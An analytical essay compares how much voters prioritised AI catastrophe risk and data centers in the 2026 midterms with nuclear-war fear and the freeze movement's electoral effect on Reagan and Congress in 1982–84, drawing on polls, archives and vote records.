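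Fewer people consider data centers a top voting issue than oppose having one nearby. While 72% opposed a local data center, 30% of registered voters told Gallup in October that data-center construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 47% said the same of the war in Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and that war as the leading issues. In an NBC poll the same month, 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue. That 3% could still matter locally if most of them live in a few counties where companies want to build.

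None of these concerns is about catastrophic harm from AI. Cheaper power would satisfy someone who objects to a data center because of electricity bills, and someone worried about jobs might prefer retraining or taxes on AI companies to safety tests. Politicians can respond to both without doing anything about extinction or loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop AI systems).

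### How many people put catastrophe first

The priority questions above treat AI as a single issue, so they give no separate figure for concern about catastrophe. If 2% of voters chose AI as the country's biggest issue, at most 2% chose it because of extinction or loss of control. The true figure is probably well below that, because worries about jobs, companies and data centers are common. A few people with the same fear may have chosen national security instead, but only 4% of voters chose that option, and more familiar threats must account for most of those choices.

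Many more people than this believe AI could be dangerous. Gallup reported in 2025 that adults were evenly divided over whether AI was a normal technological development that would help people or a new kind of threat to society. "Threat to society" could cover unemployment, fraud or fake videos as well as extinction, so fewer than half had catastrophe in mind. But the gap between half and 2% is too wide for vague wording to explain. There was a similar gap in 1983 between the many people who expected nuclear war and the few who called it the country's top problem.

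Gallup's technology category includes every complaint about computers, and its fear of war category included conventional war, so they overstate concern about AI catastrophe and nuclear war. The war category would have to overstate concern far more than the technology category to close the gap between 1% for technology and the 11% to 27% for fear of war in the mid-1980s.

### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

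In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The warning drew a lot of public attention, so it could help test whether such attention makes voters give AI a higher priority. The polls show no clear effect, but few of them could detect one.

Gallup's monthly question is the best suited to tracking change because its wording stays the same. Its technology category was at 1% in both August and September. However, the September survey began on the first of the month, so many people may have been interviewed before the attention peaked. Gallup also rounds to whole numbers, which would hide a rise from 0.6% to 1.4% but not a jump to 3% or 4% among the people interviewed.

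The rise in Navigator Research's polling, from 7% to 16%, is larger, but its previous reading was nine months earlier. Boudreau published the results on September 17, and the same survey found a sharp turn against data centers, which offers a simpler explanation for the rise than fear of extinction. Quinnipiac's late-September poll and AP-NORC's October poll both came after the resignation. They show that support for safety standards was high and that 35% counted AI among their most important voting issues, but single readings cannot show whether either figure had changed.

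At most, the evidence shows that the attention did not produce an immediate surge like the one war with Iran had produced in the spring. *The Day After* likewise had at most a small, brief effect on the public's priorities in 1983. Attention to extinction risk could still have strongly affected a small number of people, which national polls are poor at detecting.

### What congressional staff and voters made of the issue

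Senior congressional staffers did not expect AI to matter much in the 2026 midterms. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), from April, 6% of them placed AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% included the cost of living. The share choosing AI was similar among Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staffers. Their judgment was close to what voters told pollsters, so the polls gave no sign that members were overlooking a large bloc of AI voters.

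Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked about half of its 2,545 adult respondents which party would handle AI better. Democrats got 26%, Republicans got 19%, and 49% trusted neither, the highest "neither" figure of the 13 issues in the poll. On health care, by contrast, Democrats led by 44% to 21%. A voter who cared most about AI would have had trouble choosing a candidate by party label alone.

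## How candidates and the Reagan White House responded to nuclear fear

Strategists in both parties thought fear of nuclear war could cost Reagan votes, even though the economy ranked far above it in the polls. Many Democrats endorsed the nuclear freeze that the antinuclear movement demanded. Reagan and his allies in Congress instead offered substitutes, such as arms reductions and, later, missile defence. Reagan also softened his tone, talking less about fighting a nuclear war and more about preventing one.

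### What pollsters told the campaigns

Public polls in 1982 suggested that candidates risked losing votes if they opposed a nuclear freeze. Less than a week before the midterm elections, Gallup's president, Andrew Kohut, said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), that close to 70% of Americans supported a mutual, verifiable freeze. He added that 61% in a *Newsweek* poll were more likely to vote against a candidate who opposed one. But he thought the freeze could affect support for a candidate mainly in places where the two sides openly fought over it.

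In September 1983 the pollster Peter Hart gave Democrats in Congress more cautious advice. His firm and Lynch Research had interviewed 1,032 registered voters in August for the party's House campaign committee. In October the Senate campaign committee sent the confidential report to Democratic senators. A copy is in the White House aide Morton Blackwell's files at the Reagan Library, in the folder *Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee*, so at least one member of Reagan's staff obtained it.

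When interviewers asked voters to name the nation's most important problems, 18% mentioned war, peace or the arms race, and 33% mentioned jobs. When asked which party would handle each issue better, voters gave Democrats a large and growing lead on arms control, while Republicans kept a large lead on defence.

| Issue | November 1981: Democrats–Republicans | August 1983: Democrats–Republicans |
|---|---|---|
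| Limiting the nuclear arms race | 35–25 | 50–18 |
| Keeping world peace | 31–22 | 35–23 |
| Reducing unemployment | 45–22 | 53–20 |
| Ensuring a strong national defence (wording changed) | 16–62 | 24–48 |

The Democrats' lead on arms control was hard to use. The pollsters read voters 13 arguments for a Democratic majority in Congress. Only 55% found it very or fairly convincing that Democrats were working to control the arms race while Reagan went overboard on weapons. 75% found it convincing that Democrats would protect programmes like Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. The only other argument that did as badly as the one about the arms race was about limiting campaign contributions.

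The pollsters therefore advised Democrats to criticise Reagan for doing too little to make the world safer, while showing that they would meet the country's defence needs. They warned that voters did not want "peace at any price" and that Democrats would be in trouble if they seemed to offer it. The interviews ended two weeks before the Soviet Union shot down the South Korean airliner, so the results do not reflect the further distrust of the Soviets that followed.

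Reagan relied on Richard Wirthlin, who had polled for him since 1968. According to the Online Archive of California's *Richard Wirthlin papers, 1967-2005*, no president had undertaken a more comprehensive programme of opinion research than Reagan. Lawrence Wittner's history *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that Wirthlin later recalled that he and other strategists saw fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability" in 1984. Their slogan, "peace through strength", had not given Reagan the credibility they hoped for. In June, July and early August, they thought the Democratic nominee, Walter Mondale, was "within striking distance".

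Reporting from the time supports Wirthlin's memory of the fear better than his memory of a close race. Time's *There He Goes Again*, written as Reagan announced his candidacy in January 1984, describes White House polls showing that fear of war had risen markedly. Strategists worried that voters would again see Reagan as "trigger happy", as some had in 1980. His campaign chairman, Senator Paul Laxalt, had told him that people were nervous about a new cold war. Yet Reagan's planners could identify only four states he would probably lose. By midyear, according to Time's *They Also Made History*, national surveys put his lead near the final margin of 18 points. Mondale may have gained briefly around his party's July convention, but for most of the year nuclear fear was a weakness for a candidate who was comfortably ahead.

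### The House freeze votes

In early 1982, members of Congress from both parties sponsored a resolution under which the United States and the Soviet Union would "decide when and how" to achieve a nuclear freeze and then reduce their arsenals (Santese 2023, *The SDI*). In June, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favour (Christian Science Monitor, *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*).

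In the full House, Reagan's supporters backed a replacement for the freeze resolution, proposed by William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican. Under his text, the two countries would cut their forces to equal, much lower levels before freezing them, rather than freezing first. The House adopted it on August 5 by 204 to 202, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, a page in a database of congressional votes. It then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125. Several dozen members who had voted to keep the original freeze must therefore have also voted for its replacement. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1982), Reagan congratulated the House on endorsing arms control.

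The replacement gave opponents of the freeze a position they could defend to their constituents. John Rousselot, a California Republican whom a pro-freeze group had targeted over the vote, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that it was "a very positive resolution". He said he too favoured a freeze, if the two sides reached it in a constructive way. Offering such a substitute carried very little political risk for members like Rousselot, because an opponent attacking them would have had to explain why a freeze should come before reductions.

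The freeze's supporters tried again in March 1983, after the midterms enlarged the Democratic majority. NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reports that the House at first rejected attempts to exempt Reagan's build-up from the freeze, but amendments and delaying tactics then slowed the debate. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* counts more than 40 hours of debate over seven weeks. The House passed the resolution on May 4 by 278 to 149.

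The resolution was not binding, and by then members had added many exceptions to it, which Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* summarises. The United States could keep modernising and deploying nuclear weapons until both countries ratified an agreement, and it could go ahead with its planned missile deployments in Europe. Even under a freeze, it could replace old weapons one for one with weapons of the same type. Just before the final vote, Reagan's supporters added a rule that any freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

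Both sides claimed victory on the freeze resolution. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan called an immediate freeze "fundamentally flawed" but welcomed an amendment that stressed arms reductions. Illinois Issues (1983) concluded that the resolution neither endorsed his policy nor fully repudiated it. The Senate rejected a freeze that autumn.

Funding votes were a harder test of whether members had changed their position. The main test was funding for the MX, a land-based missile that carried ten warheads. In December 1982 the House voted 245 to 176 to remove $988 million for it, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 751*. A poll for Time that month found 51% of Americans opposed producing the missile and 35% supported it, and the magazine judged the votes against it politically safe. Yet soon after the House passed the freeze in May 1983, Congress authorised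 funds for the MX. The historian Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, takes this as evidence that many members' support for the freeze was mostly rhetorical.

House Democrats could therefore satisfy the freeze's supporters by endorsing it, without giving up any weapon. But pressure in Congress did affect Reagan's plans. Wittner notes that Reagan secured only 50 of the 200 MX missiles he had proposed, and that senators wanted a serious commitment to arms control in return for funding even those. Many members also objected to the missile's cost and to plans for where to base it, so fear of nuclear war was not the only reason for the reduction.

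### Candidates who ran on the freeze

A candidate who built a campaign around nuclear fear took a greater risk than one who only endorsed a freeze. In 1982 Jerry Brown, the Democratic governor of California, ran for the Senate against Pete Wilson, who opposed the freeze. In one of Brown's advertisements, celebrities said they wanted to keep working and a child said, "I want to go on living." The announcer ended by telling viewers to vote for their lives. The advertisement caused so much controversy that Brown's campaign withdrew it after a week. Even John Isaacs, a director of a pro-freeze campaign group, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that it had perhaps overstated the case against Wilson. Wilson won the seat, although Californians approved a freeze proposition the same day.

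Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, a Democrat, opposed the freeze and called for arms reductions instead. When his Republican opponent, Doug Jewett, attacked him for resisting arms control, Jackson ran an advertisement calling on the United States and the Soviet Union "not just to freeze, but reduce". He wanted to go "down to zero, if possible". This let him sound more ambitious than the freeze movement without accepting its proposal.

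By 1984 the leading Democratic candidates for president all supported a freeze, so they differed mainly in how much they emphasised it. Senator Alan Cranston of California made ending the arms race his central theme. He was co-chairman of the Senate campaign committee that had circulated Peter Hart's survey and its warning that the arms-control argument did little to persuade voters. Cranston won few votes and withdrew after the New Hampshire primary. Senator Gary Hart of Colorado, who was not related to the pollster, gave more attention to military reform and new economic ideas.

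Mondale, a former vice president, endorsed the freeze but also presented himself as the safer person to handle a crisis. During the primaries, his campaign used a ringing red telephone in an advertisement to suggest that Gary Hart was too inexperienced to answer it. According to Maar, freeze activists tended to support another candidate, Jesse Jackson, while more pragmatic members of the movement supported Mondale.

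Mondale could offer voters a clear disagreement with Reagan, but his support for the nuclear freeze exposed him to the charge that Democrats were weak on defence. One of his more effective criticisms was that Reagan had not met a single Soviet leader. Voters could agree with that without trusting Democrats to run the armed forces. But Reagan could answer it by holding a meeting, which he did in September.

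### How Reagan changed his message

In 1981 the White House worried more about antinuclear protests in Western Europe than about those at home. That November Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. Santese writes that the administration knew the Soviets would refuse and wanted them to look unreasonable. Some officials later denied this, but Wittner found that even they connected the proposal to antinuclear opinion.

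By the spring of 1982 Reagan's staff had begun to treat the American movement as a political threat. Maar quotes several of their memos. In April the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". Another aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the issue could dominate public debate at the expense of "virtually everything other than jobs". He advised against ridiculing the freeze's supporters, because their beliefs might rest on moral conviction. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, wanted to adopt the word "freeze" because he thought the administration could not otherwise win over much of the movement.

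The White House set up an interdepartmental group to carry out the response. Robert McFarlane, who chaired it and later became national security adviser, told Wittner that he gave officials a quota of at least four public appearances within 30 days. In each city they were to speak at a college, to a civic group, on drive-time radio and on another talk show. The effort lasted until about late spring 1983.

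Reagan's tone changed at about the same time. In October 1981 he had said a limited nuclear war was possible. In a radio address on April 17, 1982, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters against nuclear war, "I'm with you." On May 9, in a speech at Eureka College, he proposed the START talks to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. Santese traces the speech to recommendations from the interdepartmental group. She argues that public pressure forced Reagan to make the offer before he had completed the build-up he thought he needed to negotiate from strength.

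Reagan continued to attack the freeze itself, saying in October 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement's sincere supporters. His staff worried especially about Catholics, whose bishops were preparing a letter against the arms race. Reagan had beaten Jimmy Carter among Catholics by only 47% to 46% in 1980, and the Republican vote among them fell by seven points in 1982. Maar quotes an anonymous memo that circulated in the administration that December and recommended emphasising abortion to counter the bishops. In effect, the writer wanted to shift Catholic voters' priorities from nuclear weapons towards abortion.

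Reagan also appealed directly to evangelical Christians. In the March 1983 speech in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he asked the National Association of Evangelicals to oppose the freeze. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reported that the association's officials believed he had come because so many evangelicals were undecided. In a Gallup poll two months later, 60% of evangelicals favoured a verifiable freeze, 18% opposed it and 22% had no opinion, so Reagan had not turned most of them against the idea. But 76% doubted that the Soviets would allow the necessary inspections, so many could support the idea and still think Reagan was right to reject it in practice.

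On March 23, 1983, one week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan gave a speech announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. It was his most ambitious substitute for the freeze, meant to free people from the threat of nuclear war without requiring them to trust the Soviet Union. The physicist Edward Teller, an ally of Reagan, had written to him in July 1982 that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Santese reads the speech as part of the 1982 strategy because Reagan used the freeze movement's themes. That reading explains the speech's timing and language well, but Reagan may also have sincerely believed in missile defence, which suited his dislike of relying on nuclear retaliation.

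Reagan gave a televised speech on relations with the Soviet Union on January 16, 1984, thirteen days before he announced that he would run again. He called for dialogue and imagined two ordinary couples, one Soviet and one American, discovering how much they had in common. According to The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour (1984), he also told viewers that fears of nuclear war were understandable but mistaken. The White House scheduled the speech for the morning so that it would reach evening news programmes in Europe.

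That September Reagan gave a conciliatory speech at the United Nations and then met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House in front of a crowd of photographers. Wittner attributes the invitation to Mondale's complaint that Reagan had met no Soviet leader. Reagan told Gromyko privately that he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. The meeting produced no arms agreement, but it made Mondale's criticism harder to repeat.

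Reagan's advertising combined reassurance with the Republican advantage on defence. His best-known ad showed a bear wandering through a forest while a narrator asked whether it was smart to be as strong as the bear, in case it was dangerous. It closed with the line "Prepared for Peace". By the end of the campaign both candidates were promising peace and arms control. Mondale was left to argue about whether Reagan meant it and how best to achieve it, which was harder than presenting voters with a simple choice between peace and war.

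Reagan lost little politically by softening his tone. Most complaints came from conservatives. As early as July 1982, Terry Dolan, who led a conservative campaign group, wrote to the White House that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration". But Reagan faced no serious opponent for the Republican nomination in 1984, and few conservatives would have preferred Mondale.

Substitute proposals constrained Reagan more, because other people could hold him to them. When Mikhail Gorbachev removed the main obstacle to a treaty on medium-range missiles in 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz thought it would be "political dynamite" for the United States to abandon the zero option. Some officials had expected the Soviets to reject that proposal, but it became the basis of the treaty over the objections of many Republicans.

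### Why Reagan changed

Historians disagree about how much of this Reagan did out of fear of public opinion. Wittner argues that Reagan and his officials made disarmament a priority because of pressure from antinuclear groups and the public, some of it relayed by Congress and by anxious NATO allies. McFarlane told Wittner that the administration had regarded the freeze as "a serious partisan political threat" for 1984. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also gives weight to domestic pressure, arguing in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that activists can influence arms policy by changing electoral incentives, but also by strengthening allies in Congress and supplying ideas that officials take up.

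Other scholars put more weight on Reagan himself. *The Reagan Reversal* (Beth Fischer, 1997) dates the change in his Soviet policy to January 1984 and attributes it largely to his growing fear of an accidental nuclear war. The airliner's destruction, the broadcast of *The Day After* and a NATO exercise named Able Archer 83 had all occurred the previous autumn. Some Soviet officials may have mistaken the exercise for preparations for a real attack. But according to the Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, Reagan already held antinuclear views in the mid-1940s and never gave up his wish to eliminate the weapons.

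No single explanation fits the dates neatly. Reagan said that nuclear war could not be won in April 1982, 19 months before Able Archer. The State Department's Office of the Historian, in its official collection of documents, dates the start of Shultz's new agenda for talks with the Soviets to January–April 1983, before the war scare and the election year but when the freeze movement was at its strongest. In March 1984, two months after his conciliatory speech, Reagan was still asking his ambassador to Moscow whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or were only making propaganda, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Onsite Finding Aid* (2014). The war scare may have added to his concern, but he had evidently not decided how real the Soviet fear was.

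The records of the January speech suggest that its motive was not purely electoral. Officials discussed the need for it on November 19, 1983, and Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the White House staff, drafted it for delivery in December, according to the Office of the Historian's *158. Editorial Note*. The meeting's attendance list, in a file at the Reagan Library, includes diplomats, defence and intelligence officials and senior White House staff, but no pollster or campaign manager. Reagan complained in his diary that the press was explaining the speech as politics, and wrote that its purpose was to counter Soviet propaganda that the United States was insincere about peace. Still, the meeting included Vice President George H. W. Bush, who would be on the ballot, and everyone there knew an election was coming.

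Archival records show that White House staff saw the freeze as a political threat in 1982 and designed speeches, proposals and public appearances to weaken it. By the definition used here, nuclear fear had some electoral leverage, at least over what Reagan said and when he made his offers. What he would have done without the movement remains unknown. Aides who want action on a problem have reason to exaggerate it in memos, and officials interviewed years later may remember a closer contest than there was. Researchers can check Wirthlin's recollection against his reports from the time, such as *A Study of National Attitudes*, from May 1983, and a memo on his February 1984 survey, both held by the Reagan Library.

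Some of the most relevant papers have been slow to become public. A withdrawal sheet in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021) folder lists two April 1982 memos from Clark, one to Reagan and one to the chief of staff about the freeze. Archivists withheld both as classified in 2011. The Reagan Library (2021) warns that its other files on the freeze may have similar gaps.

Reagan's second term also helps separate electoral motives from others, because he could not run again. In January 1986 he welcomed Gorbachev's proposal to eliminate all nuclear weapons, to the dismay of his national security officials. Fear of losing office cannot explain that, although he still needed Congress to pay for weapons and allies to accept them. Electoral pressure better explains why he softened his language and offered talks in the spring of 1982 than why he welcomed Gorbachev's proposal.

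## Whether nuclear concern changed votes in 1982 and 1984

Reagan's aides feared that public concern about nuclear war would lose him votes, but election results and surveys suggest that it lost him few. In 1982 voters approved the nuclear freeze almost everywhere it was on the ballot, but many of them chose candidates for other reasons. In 1984 people who had the freeze in mind leaned towards Mondale, but they were too few to threaten Reagan. The evidence is less clear on how far members of Congress followed their districts.

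### The freeze on the ballot

Freeze measures were on the ballot in ten states and 37 cities and counties in 1982, so 30% of American voters could vote on one, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. Wisconsin voted first, in September, and approved its measure. Nine more states voted on November 2, and eight of them approved theirs, as did 28 of 30 cities and counties.

Support for the freeze varied widely by state. It won 74% of the vote in Massachusetts, 66% in New Jersey (Ballotpedia, *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*), 60% in Oregon, 59% in Rhode Island (Ballotpedia, *Rhode Island Freeze on Production and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons, Proposal 10*) and 52.3% in California (UC Law SF, 1982). Arizona rejected it.

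California's result was well below the roughly 70% support for a mutual freeze in national polls. The state's two Senate candidates had fought openly over the issue, so some of the support may have been too weak to survive a campaign against it. Midterm voters also differ from the general public, which could explain part of the gap.

None of these measures could impose a freeze. California's required the governor to send a letter urging the federal government to propose one. Arizona's would have required a similar letter and made the last Sunday in May "Peace Sunday", according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*. In Massachusetts, the wording in the City of Somerville's election archive instructed the local state senator to vote for a resolution that would only make a request. New Jersey's question proposed using the money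 saved for tax cuts and human services, which may have attracted people with little interest in arms control.

A referendum shows whether voters support a policy but not how much priority they give it, because they can vote yes without giving up anything else they want. The same person can approve the freeze and choose a senator because of taxes or party, which is how California could pass its freeze measure and elect Pete Wilson on the same day. In Oregon, campaigners noticed that areas that voted heavily for the freeze had also voted heavily for Reagan.

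Still, a referendum can worry a politician more than a poll does, because the result is official, public and, in many places, available town by town. A victory also shows that local organisers can win a campaign.

### The 1982 midterms and the House

Republicans fell from 192 House seats to 166 in 1982, and their share of the national House vote fell from 49% to 44%. These figures come from Market Opinion Research's *U.S. National Post Election Study* (1984), which the firm prepared for the Republicans' House campaign committee. The study also shows unemployment rising from 7.1% in 1980 to 9.6% in 1982. With unemployment that high, and only 3% of Gallup's respondents naming fear of war, the recession explains the losses much better than the freeze does. Nuclear concern could still have mattered in a few close races, especially where peace groups spent money.

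In the House, support for a freeze rose from 202 votes in August 1982 to 278 in May 1983. Republican losses explain only part of this increase. If every seat the Republicans lost had switched from opposing the freeze to supporting it, the total would have risen to 228. The other 50 votes must have come from members who changed sides, members who had missed the first vote, or newcomers who replaced someone of their own party. But the 1983 resolution contained many exceptions, so some members may have been responding to the weaker text rather than to their constituents.

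Districts that supported the freeze tended to elect liberals, who would have voted for it anyway, so a correlation between local support and members' votes would not show that local opinion influenced those votes. A better test is to compare members of the same party and similar ideology whose districts differed in their support for it. The referendums make this possible because they measured local opinion on the freeze directly, where researchers would otherwise have to rely on small survey samples.

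Earlier research gave little reason to expect a strong effect. A 1963 study by Warren Miller and Donald Stokes, described in the review *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection* (Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues, 2006), found that constituents' opinions influenced House votes on civil rights and social welfare but had virtually no influence on votes about foreign involvement. By the Reagan years, however, the public so clearly wanted higher defence spending that Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion*, chose the defence budget for fiscal year 1982 as a test of congressional responsiveness. That budget was the first of a series that raised defence spending by 40% in real terms over five years.

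Members of Congress may also have misjudged what their constituents thought. Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues cite interviews by Steven Kull and I. M. Destler, published in 1999, in which many members said they distrusted polls and relied on vocal constituents and the media. If members judged opinion the same way in 1982, a freeze campaign that won a local referendum would have impressed them more than a national survey, even if few yes voters cared much about the issue.

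### Foreign policy and presidential votes

Political scientists long believed that foreign policy had little effect on how Americans voted. In *Foreign Affairs and Issue Voting*, Aldrich, Sullivan and Borgida (1989) argued that it had a real effect in 1980 and 1984. For foreign policy to affect votes, they argued, voters must have coherent attitudes about it, those attitudes must come to mind when they vote, and the candidates must offer a visible choice.

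They tested these conditions with the National Election Study for both years and a Gallup survey from 1984. Respondents placed themselves and the two candidates on a seven-point scale for each issue. Baker's *The Last Waltz* (2000) tabulates the results and compares them with later elections. In 1984 about 63% of respondents could place themselves and both candidates and saw a difference between the candidates, on foreign and domestic issues alike. The typical respondent put Reagan and Mondale about 2.2 points apart on foreign and defence issues and 1.9 on domestic ones. In 1980 Reagan and Carter were 2.1 points apart on foreign issues and 1.6 on domestic ones.

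The share of respondents who named a foreign or defence issue as the most important problem was 32% in 1980 and 34% in 1984. The 1984 figure is higher than Gallup's yearly average of 23% for international problems, partly because it includes defence.

Aldrich, Sullivan and Borgida then used probit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of one of two outcomes, such as voting for the Republican rather than the Democrat, when the other factors stay the same. Their factors were foreign policy views, domestic policy views, party identification and opinions of the candidates. All four were strongly related to the vote, and foreign policy views mattered at least as much as domestic ones.

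This is the best evidence that nuclear concern could affect presidential votes, but it does not show that nuclear concern hurt Reagan. The foreign policy questions covered relations with the Soviet Union and defence spending as well as nuclear weapons. A voter who chose Reagan because he was building missiles and one who chose Mondale because he would freeze them would both strengthen the statistical relationship, but their votes would cancel out.

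The direction of causation is also uncertain. In a 1972 study of the 1968 election, Benjamin Page and Richard Brody found that many people assumed the candidate they already preferred shared their view of the Vietnam War. If people did the same with arms control in 1984, some of the apparent agreement between voters and their candidates was a result of candidate preference rather than a cause of it. Controlling for party and opinions of the candidates reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

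### What voters said in 1984

Exit pollsters asked about the freeze more directly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Voter mix is key to Reagan win* (1984) reports ABC News surveys in which 16% of voters had the freeze in mind. Two-thirds of them voted for Mondale, compared with about 41% of voters nationally.

A rough calculation gives a generous estimate of how much the freeze issue helped Mondale. If two-thirds of the 16% of voters who were freeze-minded chose him, about 36% of all other voters must have done so. Had the freeze-minded voters split the same way as the rest, Reagan would have won by about 28 points instead of 18. The true effect was probably much smaller, since many of these voters were Democrats who would have supported Mondale anyway.

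Other issues offset even that. About 15% of voters called abortion very important, and two-thirds of them chose Reagan, nearly the reverse of the split among freeze-minded voters. Military strength was crucial to 18% of Reagan's supporters, or about 11% of all voters. Freeze-minded Mondale voters made up a similar share, although the questions differed and some voters could have named both issues.

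Time's *Election '84* (1984) reports that one in five voters cited military spending as the main influence on their vote, and that 61% of those voters chose Mondale. Military spending was apparently the only issue that hurt Reagan. But voters could object to it because of the deficit, so this figure is a poor measure of nuclear fear.

Market Opinion Research interviewed 3,000 adults after the election and let them answer in their own words. The table shows how often they mentioned the nuclear arms race or arms control, with taxes for comparison. The first two rows group voters by their choice for president, and the third groups them by their choice for the House.

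| What people were asked to name | Arms race: everyone asked | Arms race: Republican voters | Arms race: Democratic voters | Taxes: everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues important to them in the election | 11% | 9% | 15% | 14% |
| Main issue differences between Reagan and Mondale | 8% | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Main differences between the local House candidates | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% |

In the first row, a larger share of Mondale's voters than of Reagan's named the arms race, but Reagan had so many more voters that the people who named it split almost evenly between the two. The remaining voters preferred Reagan by about 63% to 37%. If those who named the arms race had voted the same way, his margin would have grown by about 3 points. This is a third of the estimate from the ABC poll and, like that estimate, it includes Democrats whose votes the issue did not change.

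The last row matters most for members of the House. Voters who cared about the arms race and connected it with the presidential race usually did not connect it with their local candidates. Another 37% could not name any important difference between those candidates. An incumbent could reasonably have concluded that few voters had noticed his vote on the freeze, unless an opponent or an organised group had drawn attention to it.

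A substantial minority of people did give arms control very high priority. When Market Opinion Research asked which of seven issues would need the most attention from the federal government in 1985, 18% chose arms control, level with unemployment and just behind the budget deficit at 21%. But 14% said it needed the least attention, a larger share than for any other issue except aid to poorer families. When respondents rated 18 issues separately from zero to ten, arms control came tenth. Many of the people who gave it very high priority had just voted for Reagan.

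### How Reagan won 49 states

Many people who favoured a mutual freeze voted for Reagan, who opposed it. If the 77% support for a freeze was equally common among voters and non-voters, 23% of voters did not favour it. Reagan won 59% of the vote. Even if all of that 23% voted for him, the other 36 points came from freeze supporters, so they made up at least six in ten of his voters.

The number of states Reagan won in 1984 exaggerates how united the country was. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there, and Reagan led in nearly every region, so an 18-point national margin gave him the electoral vote by 525 to 13. The freeze would have had to move a large share of voters, or smaller numbers in many closely divided states, to change that result much.

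The recovering economy explains more of Reagan's victory than any other factor. In the ABC polls, 49% of voters said they were better off than four years earlier, and they chose Reagan by 84% to 15%, supplying about 70% of his votes. The 20% who felt worse off chose Mondale by 85% to 14%. Some of this gap reflects party loyalty, because people tend to judge the economy more favourably when their own party holds the White House. But party loyalty alone would not have raised Reagan's approval rating from a low of 35% in 1983 to 55% by June 1984, as the economy recovered (Gallup, *Public Opinion on the "4s" Through Recent History*, 2014).

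Party loyalty helps explain why Republicans who liked the freeze stayed with Reagan. In Market Opinion Research's survey, he won at least 95% of people who identified with his party or leaned towards it. But 30% of adults called themselves Republicans and 30% called themselves Democrats, so loyalty alone would have produced a fairly close election. His landslide depended on winning 73% of independents who leaned to neither party and 35% of weak Democrats. Both figures exclude Black voters.

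Convergence is a weaker explanation, at least in its simplest form, because voters saw Reagan and Mondale as further apart on foreign and defence issues than on domestic ones. They may still have believed that both candidates wanted an arms agreement and differed over how to get it. Mondale encouraged this belief somewhat by attacking Reagan's competence. In *The Second Presidential Debate of 1984* he argued that a president must "be in charge of facts", and blamed the failure of arms control on Reagan's ignorance of where the Soviets kept their missiles. This attack challenged Reagan on leadership, where he was strong. According to Time, leadership decided the vote of 28% of the electorate, and 83% of those voters chose Reagan.

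Because the public wanted both strength and negotiation, a freeze supporter could prefer Reagan without feeling any conflict. Market Opinion Research asked whether various Republican positions attracted people to the party or pushed them away. The party's toughness towards the Soviet Union attracted 57% and repelled 21%, while its position on nuclear arms control attracted 49% and repelled 28%. Many people who liked the freeze evidently thought Reagan's military build-up would help bring the Soviets to an agreement, or at least that he was serious about wanting one.

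### If politicians answered the issue first

These figures could understate the electoral power of nuclear fear. Reagan had spent more than two years softening his language and offering alternatives to the freeze. If this reassured people who would otherwise have voted against him, the issue would have had little visible effect on the 1984 vote because it had already influenced Reagan. A study of votes would then wrongly suggest that the freeze movement had failed.

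Public opinion on arms control probably moved in Reagan's favour between August 1983 and November 1984. In August 1983, voters trusted Democrats over Republicans to limit the arms race by 50% to 18%. By November 1984, far more people liked the Republican position on arms control than disliked it. The questions were different, so the size of the change is uncertain.

The economic recovery could have produced the same change, because people who become happier with a president often rate him higher on everything. In Market Opinion Research's surveys, the share of adults who thought the country was going in the right direction rose from 43% in November 1983 to 61% a year later. Reagan gave his conciliatory speech on the Soviet Union during that period, so the timing fits both explanations. The idea that his September meeting with Gromyko rescued his campaign fits the timing less well, since 66%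 of voters said they had decided before September.

Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues write that researchers still do not know how often policy makers anticipate public opinion rather than react to it. They describe work by Douglas Foyle, who argues that presidents seeking re-election treat national security as a possible weakness and try to settle such issues quickly, before a long public debate can hurt them. Reagan's behaviour in 1984 fits that theory. But under this theory, both a large effect on votes and no effect count as evidence of electoral power, so it needs a test that does not rely on the size of that effect.

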